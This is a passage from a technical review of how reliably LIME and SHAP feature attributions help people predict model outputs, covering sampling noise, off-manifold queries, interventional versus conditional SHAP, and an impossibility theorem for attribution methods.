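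Exact Shapley values would not have solved this problem. Hwang and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 subsets, enough to cover every subset of ten features, so the variation on the credit data probably came mostly from the background. An analyst who reuses one saved background will get consistent scores, but another analyst with an equally good background may get a different leading feature.

The same experiment also shows that apparent instability depends on how it is measured. Hwang and colleagues compared the distance between two runs' scores with the distance expected from a randomized baseline. Almost no pairs of runs exceeded the baseline distance, even though the order of the features often changed. When several features have nearly equal scores, a small change in the scores is enough to reorder them. This would mislead someone who remembers only the top feature, but it would matter much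 less to someone who adds up the scores, because the totals would hardly change.

### Settings and small changes to the input

Settings can change LIME's scores far more than noise does. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) uses LIME twice to explain the same prediction of a ten-feature linear model, first with four bins per feature and then with five. With five bins, all of LIME's coefficients fall to nearly zero, both in theory and in a hundred repeated runs.

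For example, suppose a feature's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10. In a linear model, binned LIME gives the feature a coefficient equal to its weight times the difference between the average value in the input's bin and the average value in the other bins. If the input's value is 1 and there are four bins, its bin runs from 0 to 5 and has an average of 2.5. The other three bins average about −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the weight. With five bins, the input falls in the middle one, from −2 to 2, which has an average of 0. The other four also average 0, so the coefficient is 0. Both coefficients correctly measure the difference between the input's bin and the others, but a reader who sees the second will conclude that the feature doesn't matter.

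The size of a LIME coefficient is hard to interpret even without such a dramatic change. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that for linear models the coefficients are roughly proportional to the model's partial derivatives, which measure how quickly the output changes with each feature. However, the constant of proportionality differs between features. In one experiment, two features had equal derivatives, but one got a much larger coefficient. The paper advises readers not to rely much on the values, but someone predicting the model's output needs them to judge whether one change outweighs another.

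The background is the most important setting for SHAP, but Patel shows that data preparation matters too. Replacing each person's age with the midpoint of one of three equal bands moved the SHAP score for age by a median of 0.0215, about 59 times the variation between runs, but changed the predicted class for only 5.8 percent of people. Patel proves that, for Kernel SHAP, this replacement has exactly the same effect as explaining an altered input against an altered background. The scores moved because the comparison changed, so the movement isn't evidence of a miscalculation.

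To study small changes to the input, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched the neighborhood of each test input for the point whose explanation differed most relative to its distance. If $e(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$, their measure is

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le 0.1} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert}$$

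A large value means explanations change quickly. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier but not for a small neural network, where neighboring inputs sometimes got very different scores. On images of handwritten digits, slight noise barely changed the network's confidence but considerably changed the explanations, especially LIME's. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues later computed a similar ratio on 20 datasets in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021). With logistic regression, the ratio averaged 2.17 for LIME and 0.172 for SHAP. Logistic regression has no sudden jumps, so LIME's higher figure probably comes from LIME rather than the model, although the ratio also depends on the scale of the scores.

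These ratios reflect more than error. LIME's scores change between runs on the same input, and dividing that change by a tiny distance gives a large number. More importantly, an accurate explanation should change when the model's behavior changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that whether explanations of an unstable model should be stable depends on their purpose. Someone debugging the model needs to see its erratic responses, while someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon may want an explanation steadier than the model. Someone predicting the model's output is closer to the debugger, because an explanation that smoothed away a real jump would lead them to the wrong answer.

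Mathematical results link stability to the smoothness of the model and the width of the neighborhood. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove that the smoother the model, the stronger the guarantee that SHAP gives similar inputs similar scores. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that scores from a version of LIME for continuous features change no faster than the model's largest gradient divided by twice the spread of the perturbations. Halving the spread makes the explanation more local but doubles this limit. An analyst who shrinks the neighborhood to improve the fit therefore risks scores that hold for a smaller region and change faster outside it.

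### How well the scores fit

Patel's experiment measured fit directly. LIME's surrogate had a median R² of 0.545, and 20.3 percent of explanations fell below 0.5. At an R² of 0.545, the standard deviation of the surrogate's errors is about two-thirds that of the model's outputs. This version of LIME kept numerical features as they were, and the median rose to about 0.62 with LIME's default bins. The surrogate was fitted to perturbations spread across much of the training data, so its fit very close to the input might be better or worse.

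Some of this error comes from LIME's design rather than from the use of a linear surrogate. The modified method in *s-LIME* (2022) raised the average R² for one time-series classifier from 0.57 to 0.84 on one dataset and from 0.70 to 0.92 on another. It did not reliably help with decision trees and random forests, whose outputs change in steps, like those of the one-feature model above.

Other researchers test LIME and SHAP on models simple enough that the most important features can be read from the model itself. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Through the looking glass*, used 35 such models trained on 14 datasets. They averaged five explanations of each prediction to reduce noise, then measured precision, the share of the explanation's top features that were also among the model's. On the Adult data, LIME's precision was 1.00 for logistic regression but 0.15 for naive Bayes,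 a classifier that combines a separate probability for each feature. They attribute LIME's failures on naive Bayes to the model's curved relationships. A linear surrogate can approximate a curve only by adjusting the coefficients of less important features, so the coefficients no longer show importance.

SHAP's precision for the same logistic regression was only 0.32. Velmurugan and colleagues used a version of SHAP that calculates scores directly from a linear model's weights, so the low figure isn't due to approximation error. Even exact scores can differ from the weights, as in the earlier example of $3x_1 + x_2$, and a reader who treats them as weights will make mistakes.

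In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) used a fairer standard for linear models, each feature's weight times its value. They ranked the features by this product and compared the ranking with LIME's and Kernel SHAP's on 40 datasets. For linear regression the average rank correlations were high, 0.885 for LIME and 0.92 for SHAP. For logistic regression they fell to 0.258 and 0.212. This is surprising because the researchers explained the log odds, which are a weighted sum just like the output of a linear regression.

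The difference seems to depend on whether the data include categories. Six of the 20 classification datasets contain only numerical features, and on those LIME's correlation for logistic regression averages 0.84 and SHAP's averages 0.68. On the other 14, which include categories such as occupation, both average about 0.01. The researchers turned each category into a column of ones and zeros, so weight times value is always zero for a category that doesn't apply. SHAP can still give that column a nonzero score, because not having a common occupation may move the prediction away from the average. At least part of the apparent failure on categorical data is therefore a disagreement about what the right score is. This makes the low averages weaker evidence of miscalculation than they appear, though Rahnama and colleagues count the result as a failed sanity check.

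Other tests also found errors, even on models that additive explanations should fit easily. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?* tested methods on models whose outputs are sums of separate contributions, and all of them eventually failed as the tasks varied. *A comparative study of additive local explanation methods based on feature influences* covered 304 datasets and found that LIME's and SHAP's approximations lacked precision for individual predictions.

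### Applying an explanation to other inputs

An explanation may fit the input it was made for and still mislead people who apply it elsewhere. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) tested this with a computer simulation. The study trained one classifier of 400 decision trees on the Adult data and another on hospital readmissions, and applied LIME explanations to every test case within a chosen distance of the explained input. It measured coverage, the share of cases within that distance, and precision, the share of the resulting predictions that matched the model. Increasing the distance raises coverage but takes the explanation farther from where LIME fitted it.

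They compared LIME with an early version of Anchor, whose rules specify when they apply. The rules were more precise than LIME at every level of coverage. LIME did especially badly on the hospital data, which has more features, making distance a poorer guide to similarity. The researchers also varied the number of explanations available to the simulated user, with LIME's distance set so that a single explanation had an average precision of at least 95 percent. As the number of explanations grew, the rules stayed more precise than LIME and covered more cases.

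The comparison favored rules in some ways. Ribeiro and colleagues were introducing their own method, and they point out that both models behaved simply over much of the data. Two rules covered 65 percent of the Adult cases and 81 percent of the hospital cases. But the simulation gave LIME's user a precise distance limit, which a real LIME display doesn't provide. Real readers have to guess how far an explanation extends, and if they apply it too widely, their precision could be lower than the simulated user's.

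People in Hase and Bansal's forward test were in a similar position. Even if every LIME explanation had fitted its own input well, the display didn't show which explanations, if any, applied to a new case.

### What more computation can fix

Defenders of LIME and SHAP can reply that more sampling reduces the noise. Quadrupling the number of perturbations halves the sampling error. Analysts can also average several runs or report the uncertainty. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), Slack and colleagues developed a Bayesian method that gives each score a credible interval, a range that probably contains the value the method is estimating.

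This reply is largely right about noise, though reducing the noise can take a lot of computation. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions once, and five times as long for five runs. They cite earlier work by Yuan and colleagues in which SHAP became more stable as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows. Summarizing the background with cluster centers takes less computation and nearly eliminates variation between runs. But on the credit data, the top three features then differed substantially from those obtained with the full background in 78 to 90 percent of comparisons. The scores were consistent because every run used nearly the same summary, but comparing predictions against that summary is different from comparing them against the full data.

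More samples don't help with poor fit either. In the one-feature example with $s = 1$, 5,000 samples would give a slope of 0.242 with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.25. That interval correctly describes the uncertainty about the fitted line, but it excludes the model's true local slope of 0. An analyst could mistake the narrow interval for a sign that the explanation is accurate. They could get some warning from a separate measure of fit such as R², which is only 0.44 here despite the 92 percent agreement on labels.

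### Learning from sixteen noisy explanations

Noise could have made it harder for people to learn from the 16 explained examples in Hase and Bansal's forward test. In Hwang and colleagues' credit experiment, the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 70 percent of runs. With that much noise, about five of 16 explanations would have a different feature ranked first. A person might conclude that the model relies on different features for different kinds of input, when the order had changed only because of random sampling.

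A careful reader could reduce the problem by looking for patterns across examples. Averaging a feature's score over 16 independent explanations cuts its noise to a quarter, if the feature appears in all of them. This is possible with a table, where every row has an age and an occupation, but much harder with film reviews, where most informative words appear in only one or two of the 16. In the counterfactual test, people couldn't average because they saw only one explanation of the original prediction.

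Poor fit wouldn't average out in the same way. If LIME understates the effect of crossing a boundary in every explanation, a person who studies 16 examples will see the same error in all of them. On the Adult data, Patel found that LIME's leading features rarely changed but its surrogate left much of the variation unexplained, so poor fit is the more plausible cause of any errors there. However, Patel used a random forest, while Hase and Bansal's participants had to predict a neural network. LIME's only clear gain in their experiment was also on the Adult data.

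These effects on learning are inferences from measurements of the scores. Neither Hwang and colleagues nor Patel tested human readers, and Hase and Bansal did not vary the noise. A direct test would use the same 16 inputs for two groups, showing one group explanations from single runs and the other explanations averaged over many runs, then compare how well each group predicts the model's outputs on new cases.

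## The case that explanations rest on unrealistic inputs

Scores can closely fit the model's outputs on the inputs a method queries and still mislead people if those inputs never occur in practice. LIME and Kernel SHAP change features separately, but real features tend to vary together. Many of their queries are therefore off-manifold inputs, which combine feature values that rarely or never occur together in real data. The model's outputs on these inputs affect the scores, even though no real prediction depends on them.

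### How off-manifold inputs arise

Suppose a lender's model uses age and years in the current job, and a 24-year-old applicant has held their job for two years. To estimate the model's expected output when only the age is known, Kernel SHAP keeps the age and takes the years in the job from a random row of the background data. If that row belongs to a 58-year-old, the model may have to score a 24-year-old who has held the same job for 30 years. LIME's default procedure for tables can produce the same applicant because it draws each feature's value separately. For text, deleting random words leaves fragments that few people would write.

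Slack and colleagues compared real records of criminal defendants with LIME-style perturbations of those records. When they compressed both sets to two dimensions and plotted them, the perturbations were distributed very differently from the records.

For some sets of features, nearly every query uses an impossible input. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the other two. If SHAP keeps the first two and draws the third from the background data, the third will almost certainly not equal their product.

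*Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) describes a model that infers the composition of an atmosphere from measurements at many wavelengths of light. A very high value at 4.3 micrometers occurs only in atmospheres dominated by carbon dioxide, where the values at 4.2 and 4.4 would also be high. Raising only the 4.3 value gives a spectrum that no real atmosphere would have. The model's response to that spectrum can be unstable and may not resemble its response to a physically possible change.

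Training fits a model to real data, so two models can agree on every real input and differ everywhere else. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) call the use of a model's outputs on unrealistic, or off-manifold, inputs a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem" and consider it the clearest reason to avoid such inputs.

But an unusual input doesn't always produce an erratic output. A linear model applies the same weights to the 24-year-old with 30 years in a job as to anyone else. The risk is greater with flexible models such as neural networks, whose behavior far from the training data is hard to predict.

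### Two versions of SHAP

Much of the debate about these queries concerns how SHAP should fill in absent features. Interventional SHAP draws their values without regard to the features that are present. Conditional SHAP draws them from the values that occur together with the present features, so for the 24-year-old it would use only the job histories of people that age. The two versions define the value of a set of known features $S$ as

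$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

where $x_S$ holds the input's actual values for the features in $S$ and $X_{\bar S}$ holds random values for the rest. Some authors write "marginal" for interventional and "observational" for conditional. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent, as they were in the earlier loan example. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but Kumar and colleagues point out that Kernel SHAP actually estimates the interventional one.

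A small example shows the difference. Two features are each 0 or 1 and always equal, so the only real inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), which are equally common. Model A outputs $x_1$ and Model B outputs $x_1 \times x_2$, so they agree on all real data. The input to explain is (1,1).

| What is known | Model A, interventional | Model B, interventional | Either model, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
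| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of $x_1$** | **0.5** | **0.25** | **0.25** |
| **Score of $x_2$** | **0** | **0.25** | **0.25** |

When interventional SHAP fixes only $x_1 = 1$, it draws $x_2$ from the background, and half of the draws produce the impossible input (1,0). The two models' scores differ because model A outputs 1 there and model B outputs 0. In model A, fixing $x_1$ raises the expected output by 0.5 in either order, and fixing $x_2$ has no effect. In model B, fixing the first feature has no effect and fixing the second adds 0.5, so each feature averages 0.25 over the two orders.

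Conditional SHAP never runs either model on (1,0) or (0,1). The value of one feature determines the value of the other, so the feature that comes first gets all 0.5 and the other gets nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 0.25 in both models. Conditional SHAP therefore gives $x_2$ half the credit in model A, even though the model doesn't use it.

Model B's interventional scores also depend on how Kernel SHAP samples absent features. It takes them all from the same background row, which keeps them consistent with one another. If it drew each absent feature separately, the expected output with no features known would be 0.25 and model B's scores would be 0.375 each.

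### Predicting real inputs

A person tested only on real inputs doesn't need to know whether the model is A or B, because the correct answers are the same for both. Suppose they have studied explanations of both (1,1) and (0,0). The scores for (0,0) are the same size as those for (1,1) but negative. To predict the model's output on a new input, they start from 0.5 and add the score that each feature value received in the explanation where it appeared.

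| Input | Model A | Model B | Implied by A's interventional scores | Implied by B's interventional scores | Implied by conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A person can predict both models perfectly on the real inputs using any of the three sets of scores. The interventional scores also show a difference between the models that a test can detect only if it includes (1,0) or (0,1). On those inputs, a person can predict model A correctly from its interventional scores but can't decide from its conditional scores.

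So off-manifold queries can change an explanation without harming anyone who uses it to predict the model's outputs on real inputs. They do harm only if the person relies on just part of the explanation. For example, suppose a model C outputs a quantity with no upper limit, such as a price. It matches A and B on real inputs, but outputs 3 on (1,0) and 0 on (0,1). Its interventional scores for (1,1) are 1 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. A person who adds both scores to 0.5 still gets the correct output, 1. A person who remembers only that a high $x_2$ lowers the output will be wrong on every real input, because the output on real inputs is always higher when $x_2$ is 1. Conditional SHAP would give C the same scores as A and B, 0.25 for each feature.

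Frye and colleagues found misleading scores of this general kind in a simulation. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99 percent of them, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1 percent, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value from the other 15. They trained a model that identified the outliers perfectly, then counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features had the five highest scores. About a quarter of interventional explanations were wrong with the least noise, and about two-thirds were wrong with the most. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

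The errors came from the queries, which combined some features from one point with others from another. These combinations often mixed high and low readings, and the model correctly classified such mixtures as outliers. SHAP was therefore comparing the real outlier with artificial ones. This is close to a worst case for interventional SHAP, because the model's only task was to detect combinations that are rare in real data. An ordinary classifier need not respond so strongly to them.

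Frye and colleagues ran an experiment on real data, which is more relevant to ordinary models. They trained a neural network to predict whether an abalone, a shellfish, was older or younger than the median. The data include four weights and three lengths, all closely related. They averaged each feature's scores across the dataset to estimate how much it contributed to the network's accuracy. The interventional and conditional averages differed drastically, and one feature had a large negative interventional average, which would wrongly suggest that it made the network less accurate. Someone trying to learn which measurements predict the network's output could be misled in the same way, but Frye and colleagues did not test this with people.

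### True to the model or true to the data

Several papers argue that off-manifold queries are the right way to explain a model. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish a property of a real person or object from the number that someone enters into an algorithm. Age and job tenure are related in the world, but a user can enter any combination, and the algorithm's output depends only on what they enter. Janzing et al. argue that to measure the effect of one input, we should set it to a value and leave the others at their usual distribution, as interventional SHAP does. They use model A to show that conditional SHAP gives a score to a feature that has no effect on the output. In their view, Kernel SHAP's supposed approximation is the correct definition, and replacing it with better conditional estimates is a mistake.

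In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found the same problem in a trained model. They fitted a linear model that used only three of the ten features in data on 442 diabetes patients. Conditional SHAP gave nonzero scores to the other seven. An auditor could conclude from such scores that a model uses a sensitive feature when it does not.

Sundararajan and Najmi also showed that conditional SHAP can fail when it uses the training data directly. If no other patient has exactly the same body mass index, knowing that number identifies the patient and fixes the model's output. When every feature's value is unique to the patient, whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, so averaging over every order gives all the features equal scores. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close values must be to count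 as equal. They prefer a method that replaces absent features with the values of one chosen reference input. That method gives no credit to unused features, but it still mixes values from two inputs, so it can also create unrealistic combinations.

Frye and colleagues answer that interventional SHAP isn't a controlled study of what a model computes, because it runs the model on inputs for which training didn't determine its behavior. They also compared two neural networks that predict income from census data and make the same prediction for 98.5 percent of the data. Interventional SHAP gave sex an average score of zero in one network, while conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both. Frye and colleagues consider the zero a failure because the two networks make nearly the same predictions for real people. By Janzing and colleagues' definition, zero is correct for an input that has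 no effect when changed alone. Each side is right about a different quantity. Changing only the recorded sex has no effect on that network's output, but learning someone's sex still helps an observer predict that output.

Another experiment confirms that conditional scores describe the information in features. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether someone had used LSD, based on ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the questions and calculated how much accuracy each question added on average. These averages agreed with the original forest's conditional scores but not with its interventional ones.

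Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and conditional scores "a catch-22," because interventional scores depend on irrelevant extrapolation and conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists. If model A's data had a third feature that always equaled the other two, conditional SHAP would give each of the three a score of about 0.167 instead of 0.25. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding a duplicate feature can also change the scores of features unrelated to it. An exact calculation needs a separate conditional distribution for each of the $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features, so analysts have to estimate these distributions. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that conditional scores inherit the errors of these estimates, so people who receive them may avoid the extrapolation problem but still get inaccurate scores.

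Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. For a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by their scores and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking than the conditional one. An applicant who wants to change the lender's decision needs explanations that are true to the model. The result is partly explained by the test's design, which changed features one at a time and left related features alone, as interventional SHAP does. When an applicant's income rises in practice, other features may change too.

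Chen and colleagues' other experiment favored conditional SHAP. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them, then trained a linear model with Lasso, which tends to pick one feature from a group of related ones. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes because they credited related genes that the model had left out. Chen and colleagues call this being true to the data.

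They got a similar benefit by keeping interventional scores and replacing Lasso with Elastic Net, a type of regression that spreads weight across related features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional estimates took six hours. The result also shows that interventional scores can depend on which of several similarly accurate models training happens to produce.

### The dispute since 2020

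Some later proposals combine the two approaches. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that outputs on very unlikely inputs count for little. The scores then add up to a difference in this product, so a reader can't simply add them to recover the prediction. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits each score into a part that comes from the model and a part from the relationships between features. In the example, a reader could then see that model A doesn't use $x_2$ but that $x_2$ still predicts its output.

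*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024), however, argues that conditional SHAP infers causation from correlation and that analysts should avoid it. Researchers also disagree about which version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the interventional version as dominant in recent papers and in the most common software, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says that the conditional version "has become standard."

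Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, says the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP "is not a settled matter" because they measure different things. Interventional SHAP measures the effect of changing a feature, and conditional SHAP measures the information the feature carries about the prediction. Gnasso reports that recent releases of widely used SHAP software default to the interventional version, so people who see SHAP explanations probably see interventional scores unless the analyst chose otherwise.

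Whether conditional or interventional SHAP is more useful for predicting a model depends on the test. In forward simulation on real inputs, related features keep their usual relationships, so people need something closer to what conditional SHAP measures, which is the information a feature carries. If the test changes one feature and leaves the rest alone, they need the effect of that change, which is closer to what interventional SHAP measures. Neither version gives the model's output for a particular new input, since both average over many inputs.

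### Do people do better with realistic replacement values?

If off-manifold queries cause much of the difficulty, people should do better with conditional scores, at least on real inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, including interventional and conditional ones. In 3,735 reviews, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, judged whether cases were risky. They saw the model's risk score with either one version of the explanation or none, and the display was otherwise the same.

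No version reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.99 times as high with conditional scores as with no explanation, and 0.76 times as high with interventional scores. The standard errors imply 95 percent intervals of about 0.68 to 1.44 and 0.53 to 1.09, so the study can't show that either version was better than the other. It did find an effect on confidence, with the odds of reporting higher confidence 1.58 times as high with conditional scores as with no explanation.

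This is only indirect evidence about simulation, because participants judged the cases and did not predict the model's output. The conditional scores were also less accurate estimates. To produce explanations quickly, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a separate model to approximate each type of score. The top feature in these approximations matched that of a slower Kernel SHAP calculation 63 percent of the time for conditional scores and 80 percent for interventional ones. Approximation errors might have cancelled out any benefit from realistic replacement values.

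Hase and Bansal's experiment also allows a rough comparison between realistic and unrealistic replacements. For the income data, their Prototype explanations included importance scores as well as a similar case. They calculated each feature's importance by replacing its value with values predicted from the person's other features, much as conditional SHAP would. Yet the measured gain was much smaller with Prototype than with LIME, which drew replacements for each column separately. This gives no sign that realistic replacements solve the problem, though it doesn't show that they are worse, because the intervals are wide and Prototype explained a different classifier.

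In Arora and colleagues' study of hotel reviews, unrealistic queries can't explain the small gain from the logistic regression's word weights, because those weights came directly from the model.

### Classifiers built to deceive

Slack and colleagues showed that someone can build a classifier whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide the feature it bases its decisions on. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) replicated the finding on one dataset. The explanations can therefore fail completely while the classifier's decisions on real people stay the same. An auditor can't treat a harmless-looking explanation as proof that a classifier is fair, especially if its owner has a reason to hide something.

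The finding is much weaker evidence about why people gain little in simulation studies, because nobody designed Hase and Bansal's networks to mislead an explanation method. An ordinary model might behave strangely on unrealistic inputs by accident, but testing a deliberately deceptive one doesn't show how often that happens or how much it distorts the scores. Someone would have to measure both on the models that people tried to predict.

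### When the test inputs are unrealistic too

The argument so far has assumed that people have to predict the model on real inputs. Hase and Bansal's forward test fits that assumption because it used real reviews and records, but their counterfactual test doesn't. They acknowledge that their edited reviews are "regularly out of the data distribution," because no real review would use such words. They kept these reviews because the network must produce some output for any input, and they wanted to cover all of its possible behavior.

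To edit a review, they replaced up to five words. They generated 10,000 edited versions of each input, then picked one at random from those that kept or changed the prediction, depending on what the item required. They note that realistic edits are especially hard to construct when they have to change the prediction. For example, the review whose prediction changed contains the phrase "Vibrant with devoid events." If the model behaved unusually on such phrases, participants would have had to predict that behavior too.

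The edited income records can be unrealistic as well. Hase and Bansal randomly chose which features to edit and replaced each value with one drawn uniformly from the other possible values. The Adult data record both sex and family relationship, so changing only one can produce a woman listed as a husband.

Unrealistic queries are therefore not automatically a fault in this test. If the network responds oddly to a record of a female husband, an explanation based only on realistic records could miss it, while LIME's perturbations might include that combination. LIME's queries still differ from the test edits, because LIME picks categories about as often as they occur in the training data, while the edits treat common and rare categories alike.

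For reviews, the two kinds of unrealistic input have less in common, because LIME deletes words while the test replaced them. An explanation based on realistic replacements might not help either, because the test's edited sentences are themselves unrealistic.

If unrealistic queries were the main reason for small gains, LIME should have helped more in the counterfactual test, which included such inputs, than in the forward test, which did not. Its gains on the two tests were almost equal, but the intervals are so wide that the study could easily have missed a real difference. The tests also differed in other ways, such as how much people had to remember.

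## The view that accurate attributions omit what a predictor needs

Even if LIME and SHAP queried only realistic inputs and computed every score without error, people might gain little at predicting models, because a score can be correct by its own definition without showing what the model will do next. On this view, people mispredict the model because the attribution doesn't contain the answer, so more accurate scores wouldn't help.

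### Two models with the same score

With a single feature, SHAP has no other features to average over. The score is the model's output minus its average output over the background:

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

If a model with a single feature outputs 0.8 for an input and 0.5 on average, that feature's SHAP score is 0.3, whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output.

Suppose a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the input to explain is 0.8. A "rising" model outputs the feature's value. A "peaked" model's output rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.75, then falls linearly to 0 as the feature reaches 1. A "clipped" model outputs the feature's value above 0.6 and 0 everywhere else.

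| Model | Output at 0.8 | Average output | SHAP score at 0.8 | Output at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Peaked | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Clipped | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.9 |

A SHAP display would look the same for the rising and peaked models. But if the label changes at 0.5, moving the feature to 0.9 changes only the peaked model's label. Conversely, the clipped model behaves exactly like the rising model near the input but gets a higher score, because its outputs are lower far from the input.

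A feature's score can change sign while the model stays the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model $x_1 - x_2^2$ and a person whose second feature is 4. At that point, raising the feature lowers the output at a rate of 8 per unit. The feature's Shapley value is −3 if its background values are spread evenly from 2 to 5, and 12 if they are spread evenly from 2 to 8. Both values are correct, because each equals the background average of $x_2^2$ (13 or 28) minus the person's 16. Someone who took the score of 12 as a reason to raise the feature would lower the output.

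Heat maps can also omit what a predictor needs. *Signal or noise?*, a study of neural networks that classify electrocardiograms, notes that a highlight on the T-wave, one part of the heartbeat's trace, could refer to the wave's height, its shape, or the length of the interval it ends. A doctor can see which part of the trace is important without knowing which change to it would alter the network's output.

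### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for any attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the input being explained.

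The user in the theorem has to decide which of two ways the model behaves when one feature moves by up to $\delta$ and the others stay fixed. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the approval probability rises with income, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees the scores $\Phi(f)$ for one input and applies any rule $h$, even a coin flip, that gives the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

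Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that they reject it when the alternative is true. Both take the worst case over all models that behave as the hypothesis describes:

$$\text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f))$$

$\mathcal{F}_0$ contains the possible models that fit the null hypothesis, and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those that fit the alternative. The theorem states that, for every rule,

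$$\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \text{Sens}(h)$$

A user can reach this limit while ignoring the explanation. Flipping a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, and always rejecting the null hypothesis gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. So in the worst case, no way of interpreting the attribution scores does better than guessing.

The proof constructs a model with any chosen behavior near the input and any chosen score:

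1. Make the model depend on one feature only, and give it the chosen behavior within $\delta$ of the input. By linearity, every other feature scores zero.
2. Outside that range, continue the output as a straight line. By completeness, the feature's score is the output at the input minus the average output.
3. Tilt the line until the average produces the chosen score. This doesn't affect the behavior near the input.

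Bilodeau and colleagues do this once for each hypothesis and choose the same score both times. The two models then have identical attributions, so the user rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $q$ for both. Specificity is at most $1-q$ and sensitivity is at most $q$, so they can't add up to more than 1.

The user in the theorem doesn't see the model's output, though participants in experiments usually do. Seeing it wouldn't help the user tell the two behaviors apart if they agree at the input, as the rising and peaked models do at 0.8.

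### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires the background to include at least one training example whose value for the feature is outside the tested range. It also requires a set of possible models rich enough to include the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but linear models are not. A user who knows that a model is linear can calculate a feature's exact weight by dividing its SHAP score by the difference between its value and its average.

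Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, so the theorem doesn't show how often training produces models like those in the proof, or that people fail on typical models. A lender's network probably doesn't penalize higher incomes, and a loan officer who assumes it doesn't will often be right. But the theorem implies that when people correctly infer a direction from SHAP scores, they are relying on assumptions about the model that they can't confirm from the scores.

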